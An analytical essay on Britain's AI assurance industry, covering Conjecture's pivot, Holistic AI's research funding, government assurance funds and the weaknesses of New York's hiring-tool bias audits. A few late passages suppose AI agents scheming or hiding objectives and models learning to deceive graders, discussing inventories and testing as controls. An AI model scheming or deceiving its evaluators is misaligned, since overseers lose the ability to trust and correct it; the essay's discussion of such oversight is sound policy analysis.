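Leahy saw this as a fortunate match between safety and commerce, because a system that does only what it is told benefits both people who worry about losing control of AI and companies that want dependable software. He may be right, but it also fits Hobbhahn's warning about getting pulled sideways, since a company that needs customers has a reason to find its most saleable idea the most promising. Leahy's explanation was that the earlier research had not worked, and nothing public contradicts him.

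By the end of that year Conjecture was describing its work as a kind of software engineering. Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, still expected AI on its current path to replace humanity, and argued that developers should build it as understandable software instead. They harshly criticised the kind of evaluations Apollo sells. A software engineer can test each part of a program separately, they pointed out, but nobody knows how to do that with a neural network, so a good score is weak evidence about the cases the evaluation missed. Conjecture's *Tactics* advertises the resulting product as "Programming for the AI Era" and promises that users can review every step of a process.

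In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down. Over the previous four years, the company had moved from studying language models to selling an alternative way of using them. Leahy became US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI.

Investors' money reached alignment research at Conjecture, at least in the first two years, but there is no evidence that customers' money did. One failure is weak evidence about the business model, since most start-ups fail. But Conjecture's history shows that founders who care about safety and fully control their company may still move away from the research they founded it to do. Apollo's independent directors are partly a protection against that, although such directors could not have helped with dead ends in the research itself.

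### Holistic AI's unknown research budget

Holistic AI is the most important case for the cross-subsidy argument because its main business is compliance, but it is also the case with the least financial evidence. The company doesn't seem to have published a research budget, and it isn't publicly known to have received a research grant or funded a doctoral student.

The company has certainly paid for research in some sense, because its staff write papers. CorrSteer has authors affiliated with both the company and University College London. If the company paid their salaries while they worked on it, compliance customers or investors helped fund technical AI research. If the university paid, a public institution was supporting a private company's research record. Both may have contributed.

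The sums were probably modest. CorrSteer needed only small, free models, so most of the cost would have been the researchers' time. If the project took one person a year, it might have cost Holistic AI about £100,000. A company could spend that much on marketing, and a paper at a leading conference is good marketing for a firm that wants clients to believe it understands AI. To the extent that papers win customers, they pay for themselves without a subsidy.

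Even if Holistic AI were proven to have funded CorrSteer with commercial income, it would not have funded frontier safety research, because CorrSteer falls just outside that category. Supporters of the cross-subsidy argument would need to find a compliance firm that funds work on a topic such as deception or loss of control, and no British example seems to be known.

### The government's attempt to fill the gap

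The government does not expect the market to pay for enough research on assurance. In its 2025 roadmap, DSIT wrote that innovation in assurance needs funding and that "market incentives for investment in this area are currently weak". It also noted that outside firms often can't see how developers build their systems, which makes it hard to invent tools for the next generation of AI. Such a firm risks spending money on a test that is out of date before it is finished.

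This is the best general evidence against widespread cross-subsidy, because an industry that already put its profits into new methods would have less need of public money. It is far from conclusive, because DSIT did not publish figures for what firms spend on research, and a department that wants to set up a fund has a reason to emphasise the gap.

DSIT had already paid for research on bias audits through its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which gave more than £500,000 to four teams working on healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education. The challenge ended in March 2025, and the teams' methods are public. Compliance firms can now use this research, but taxpayers paid for it rather than the firms' compliance income.

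The AI Assurance Innovation Fund is much larger, at £11 million, and is meant to support new ways to deal with the risks of highly capable AI. It could pay for a five-person research team for about nine years. DSIT planned to open the first round of applications in spring 2026.

By early December there was no public sign that the round had opened or made any awards. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in an international directory of AI policies, listed the fund as "active" in July but named no recipients. That label is weak evidence that the fund was paying out money, since the same entry gives its starting year as 2023, two years before the government announced it. The planned break-up of DSIT may have delayed the fund, but the government does not seem to have explained what happened.

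If the awards come, they may not go mainly to frontier safety research. According to the OECD, the fund will pay for research, prototypes and pilot projects, with a focus on the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy. DSIT also wants to explore using it for pilots at its AI Adoption Hubs, which encourage businesses to use AI. A better way to check an AI agent in a bank would fit those aims well. A study of why models learn to deceive their graders might fit the fund's stated concern with highly capable AI, but it would be harder to link to one of the eight sectors.

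## Whether the compliance services reduce risk

Even if compliance income pays for no frontier safety research, the compliance work might itself make AI safer. An auditor who stops a hiring tool from rejecting people because of their race has prevented harm. If audits don't prevent harm, the charge of relabelling is more serious, because customers and the public get neither the research nor the protection that the word "safety" suggests.

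An audit removes a fault only if the auditor finds it and the client fixes it. Suppose auditors examine 100 hiring tools, of which 20 are unfair. If they detect half of the unfair tools and clients repair half of those, the audits lead to five repairs. The ten unfair tools they miss stay in use with a clean report, which may make their owners less watchful.

### One audit, step by step

Suppose an employer asks Holistic AI to audit software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Going by Holistic AI's published account, its usual stages would run roughly as follows:

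1. **Triage.** The auditors and the client document the system together, including what goes in and what comes out. A tool that helps to decide who gets a job would probably get a high risk level.
2. **Assessment.** If the client chooses to examine bias, the auditors pick a measure and a threshold that suit the tool, and run the test.
3. **Mitigation.** The auditors might recommend a technical change, such as deleting a postcode field that acts as a stand-in for race, or a non-technical one, such as making a named manager responsible for the tool.
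4. **Assurance.** If the results are good enough and the client makes the changes, the auditors declare that the tool conforms to the relevant standard or law.
5. **Reporting.** The client receives a report on the main risks and how to reduce them. Once it has acted, the auditors can assess the tool again.

Only the changes in the third step make the tool fairer, and the client must make them. The second assessment is the best way to find out whether the changes worked. Holistic AI's account gives no figures for how many clients make the recommended changes or come back for another test.

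### What an impact ratio leaves out

New York's law on hiring tools requires much less than this, mainly impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. The official rules, reproduced with City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), include a worked example. The tool in the example advances 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants:

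impact ratio = (170 ÷ 390) ÷ (412 ÷ 797) = 43.6% ÷ 51.7% = 0.84

American regulators generally use the four-fifths rule of thumb, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. A ratio of 0.84 would therefore pass, even though about 32 more Black applicants would have advanced at the white applicants' rate. The ratio also doesn't show what caused the gap or whether the tool picks good candidates, since a tool that chose people at random would score close to 1.

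The example leaves out 250 people because their sex or race is unknown. If 38 of them were Black, the same share as among the other applicants, and the tool rejected all 38, the ratio would fall to 0.77. In the extreme case where all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the ratio would be 0.51.

Auditors may also exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's example, they could therefore omit the only ratio below 0.8, which is for Native American women. The tool advanced seven of the 17 women in this group. The exclusion has a statistical reason, since one more successful applicant would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. But it means the audit offers little protection to the smallest groups.

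Some tools give each applicant a score instead of selecting people. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews the top 20, no woman gets an interview.

Before the city adopted its final rules, Holistic AI's own researchers argued in *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) that this measure ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores and so "cannot reliably detect bias". They found that it could fail on real recruitment data as well as in theory. This criticism is to the company's credit, but Holistic AI still sells audits under a law whose measure its researchers consider unreliable.

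### What happened in New York

The law took effect in July 2023, and the first large study of compliance, *Null Compliance* (2024), followed within months. In the study, 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers for the documents that the law requires covered employers to post. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

The missing reports do not prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so two companies can use identical software and only one may need an audit. Some may also have posted reports that the students didn't find. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can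 count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad ratio, because it gives potential claimants evidence for a discrimination case. Such a case could cost much more than the maximum fine, which the researchers put at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than a year spent collecting every audit the team could find. By November 2024 they had 44 reports, covering 116 audits. Holistic AI, a London firm, produced about a fifth of the reports, the joint highest share of any auditor, so the study is partly a check on its work.

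In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The audits can therefore reveal possible discrimination, even though the law does not require anyone to act on it. But the data were often poor:

- In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Depending on who those people were, up to 70% of the ratios that the researchers could check might really have been below 0.8. On a milder assumption, that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure was 28%.
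- About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. Some of these data were random numbers, which can't show how a tool treats anybody.
- Employers could rely on data pooled from several companies, so an audit might contain little or nothing about the employer that posted it.

These figures are for all 11 auditors together and don't show whether Holistic AI's work was better or worse than average.

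To find out whether audits reduce bias, researchers would need to follow the same tools over time. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors to 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, but some used data from the same period as the earlier reports, and the reports often didn't identify which version of a tool the auditor had tested. High ratios in published audits could mean either that employers had repaired or dropped unfair tools or that employers with bad results had kept them private.

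DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 report by the New York State comptroller, who audits public bodies. The report covers New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. City officials had reviewed audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department responsible.

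Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits. The review therefore found possible faults among employers that had made some effort to comply, and did not examine the others. The city replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another, but refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

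Stricter enforcement may be coming. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that the department has more money and staff and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but requires employers to notify applicants instead of commissioning audits (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). Courts there may still consider an employer's bias tests in a discrimination case, which gives careful employers some reason to run them.

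New York's experience is good evidence that legally requiring employers to publish a number achieves little when they decide whether the requirement applies to them and officials rarely check. It is weaker evidence against audits in general, because a client that wants to find faults can pay for a much more thorough audit.

### Quality and access in Britain

Britain has no comparable collection of published audits. In its 2025 roadmap, DSIT wrote that the quality of assurance goods and services "is currently unclear", partly because the technical standards for judging them are still developing. Buyers therefore can't easily tell a rigorous audit from a superficial one.

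DSIT also stated, citing a World Privacy Forum report, that "as much as 38%" of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm. That report, *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), made the narrower finding that more than 38% of the tools it reviewed "either mention, recommend, or incorporate" at least one of three measures that academic research had shown to be problematic. A guide that only mentioned such a measure would count.

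The limited sample consisted mainly of tools that governments and international bodies had published, promoted or catalogued by October 2023. Many were questionnaires or written guidance. *The well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, refers to 18 tools used by national governments. If those were the whole sample, "more than 38%" would mean seven tools.

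The criticised measures include the four-fifths rule and SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for estimating which inputs led a model to a decision. Each has legitimate uses but can mislead people who apply it in the wrong setting. Kaye and Dixon's warning that a bad tool can create false confidence also applies to commercial products, but their 38% figure is not an estimate of the share of products on the British market that are harmful.

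*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) cites an earlier review which found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came without even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective in practice. Customers therefore have no good way to know whether those tools work well.

Assurance providers told DSIT that they often couldn't get the information they needed from clients. Clients may want to protect trade secrets, may prioritise launching a product, or may not realise that their systems are risky. Some have no established way of recording information about their systems, so they have little to share even if they are willing.

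In hiring, the employer usually rents the tool from another company, and neither the employer nor its auditor may be able to see how that company trained it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules don't specify how auditors should get access, or whether they should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process. An auditor who sees only the numbers of applicants and selections can calculate an impact ratio, but needs access to the tool or its data to find out that a postcode field, for example, causes the gap in selection rates. Without knowing the cause, the auditor can't recommend the right fix. Holistic AI also accepts that access can limit how deep its audits go.

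### Evidence that checks find faults

The best British evidence for the value of checking comes from a regulator. The Information Commissioner's Office audited organisations that develop or provide AI recruitment tools, all of which had volunteered for inspection. According to the DRCF, it found "considerable areas for improvement" in how they protected data and managed AI risks. Organisations that volunteer are probably more careful than average, so other recruitment tools may well have worse faults. The DRCF does not report how many faults the organisations fixed.

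Before the wider use of live facial recognition, which compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist, police forces had the National Physical Laboratory independently test its accuracy and bias. Karner and colleagues explain that the laboratory subcontracted some of the work to a private company. A false match can lead officers to stop an innocent person, so a test that identified unsafe settings could directly prevent harm. Karner and colleagues do not describe the results.

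*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* also describes a trial of a new assurance process on two real AI systems, along with interviews with experts. The paper reports initial evidence that the process could diagnose problems and suggest suitable solutions. Two systems are too few to show how well the process would work across a market.

Few public accounts follow a commercial audit from the discovery of a fault to its repair. That is only weak evidence that repairs are rare, because the client normally owns the report and has little reason to advertise that its software was biased. For the same reason, an assurance firm can't easily prove its worth to outsiders. It could, however, publish anonymous totals, such as how many serious faults it found in a year and how many were gone when it retested.

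### Ordinary systems and frontier risk

Compliance firms also sell inventories and record-keeping, which arguably matter more for safety than any single audit, because an organisation can't oversee an AI system it doesn't know it has. The New York comptroller found this problem when he examined four state agencies. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* quotes his complaint that there was "no inventory, limited training, and inadequate safeguards", even though agencies were using AI to monitor inmates and detect licence fraud.

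The same basic controls could help with more capable systems. Suppose a bank's inventory lists 40 AI agents in its offices, three of which can change payroll records but don't need that access for their work. Removing the access prevents ordinary mistakes and would also limit what a scheming agent could do. If a developer announced that one of its models was scheming, the bank could use the inventory to identify which agents to switch off. Incident records have already helped at the frontier, as in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

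This is a stronger case for good record-keeping than for the firms that sell it to banks. The most severe risks may arise inside the few companies that build frontier models, and those companies are not known to buy Holistic AI's platform. There also seems to be no study of whether organisations with better inventories cope better with more capable AI.

Bias audits are even less useful against scheming. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of current assurance, argues that behavioural testing is often adequate for properties such as demographic bias or resistance to specified kinds of failure, but can't establish that a model has no hidden objectives. An auditor can define such faults in advance and measure them, and a CV-ranking tool does not conceal them.

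Mandated testing of frontier models is a separate service with different clients, but it also depends on more than the tester's skill. Brundage and colleagues write that many of their proposals for auditing frontier developers rely on, or would benefit greatly from, protection for whistleblowers, clear liability for harm, and rules that make companies disclose enough to give auditors significant claims to check. New York's law had no equivalent of these disclosure rules, since an employer could avoid an audit by deciding that its tool was not covered.
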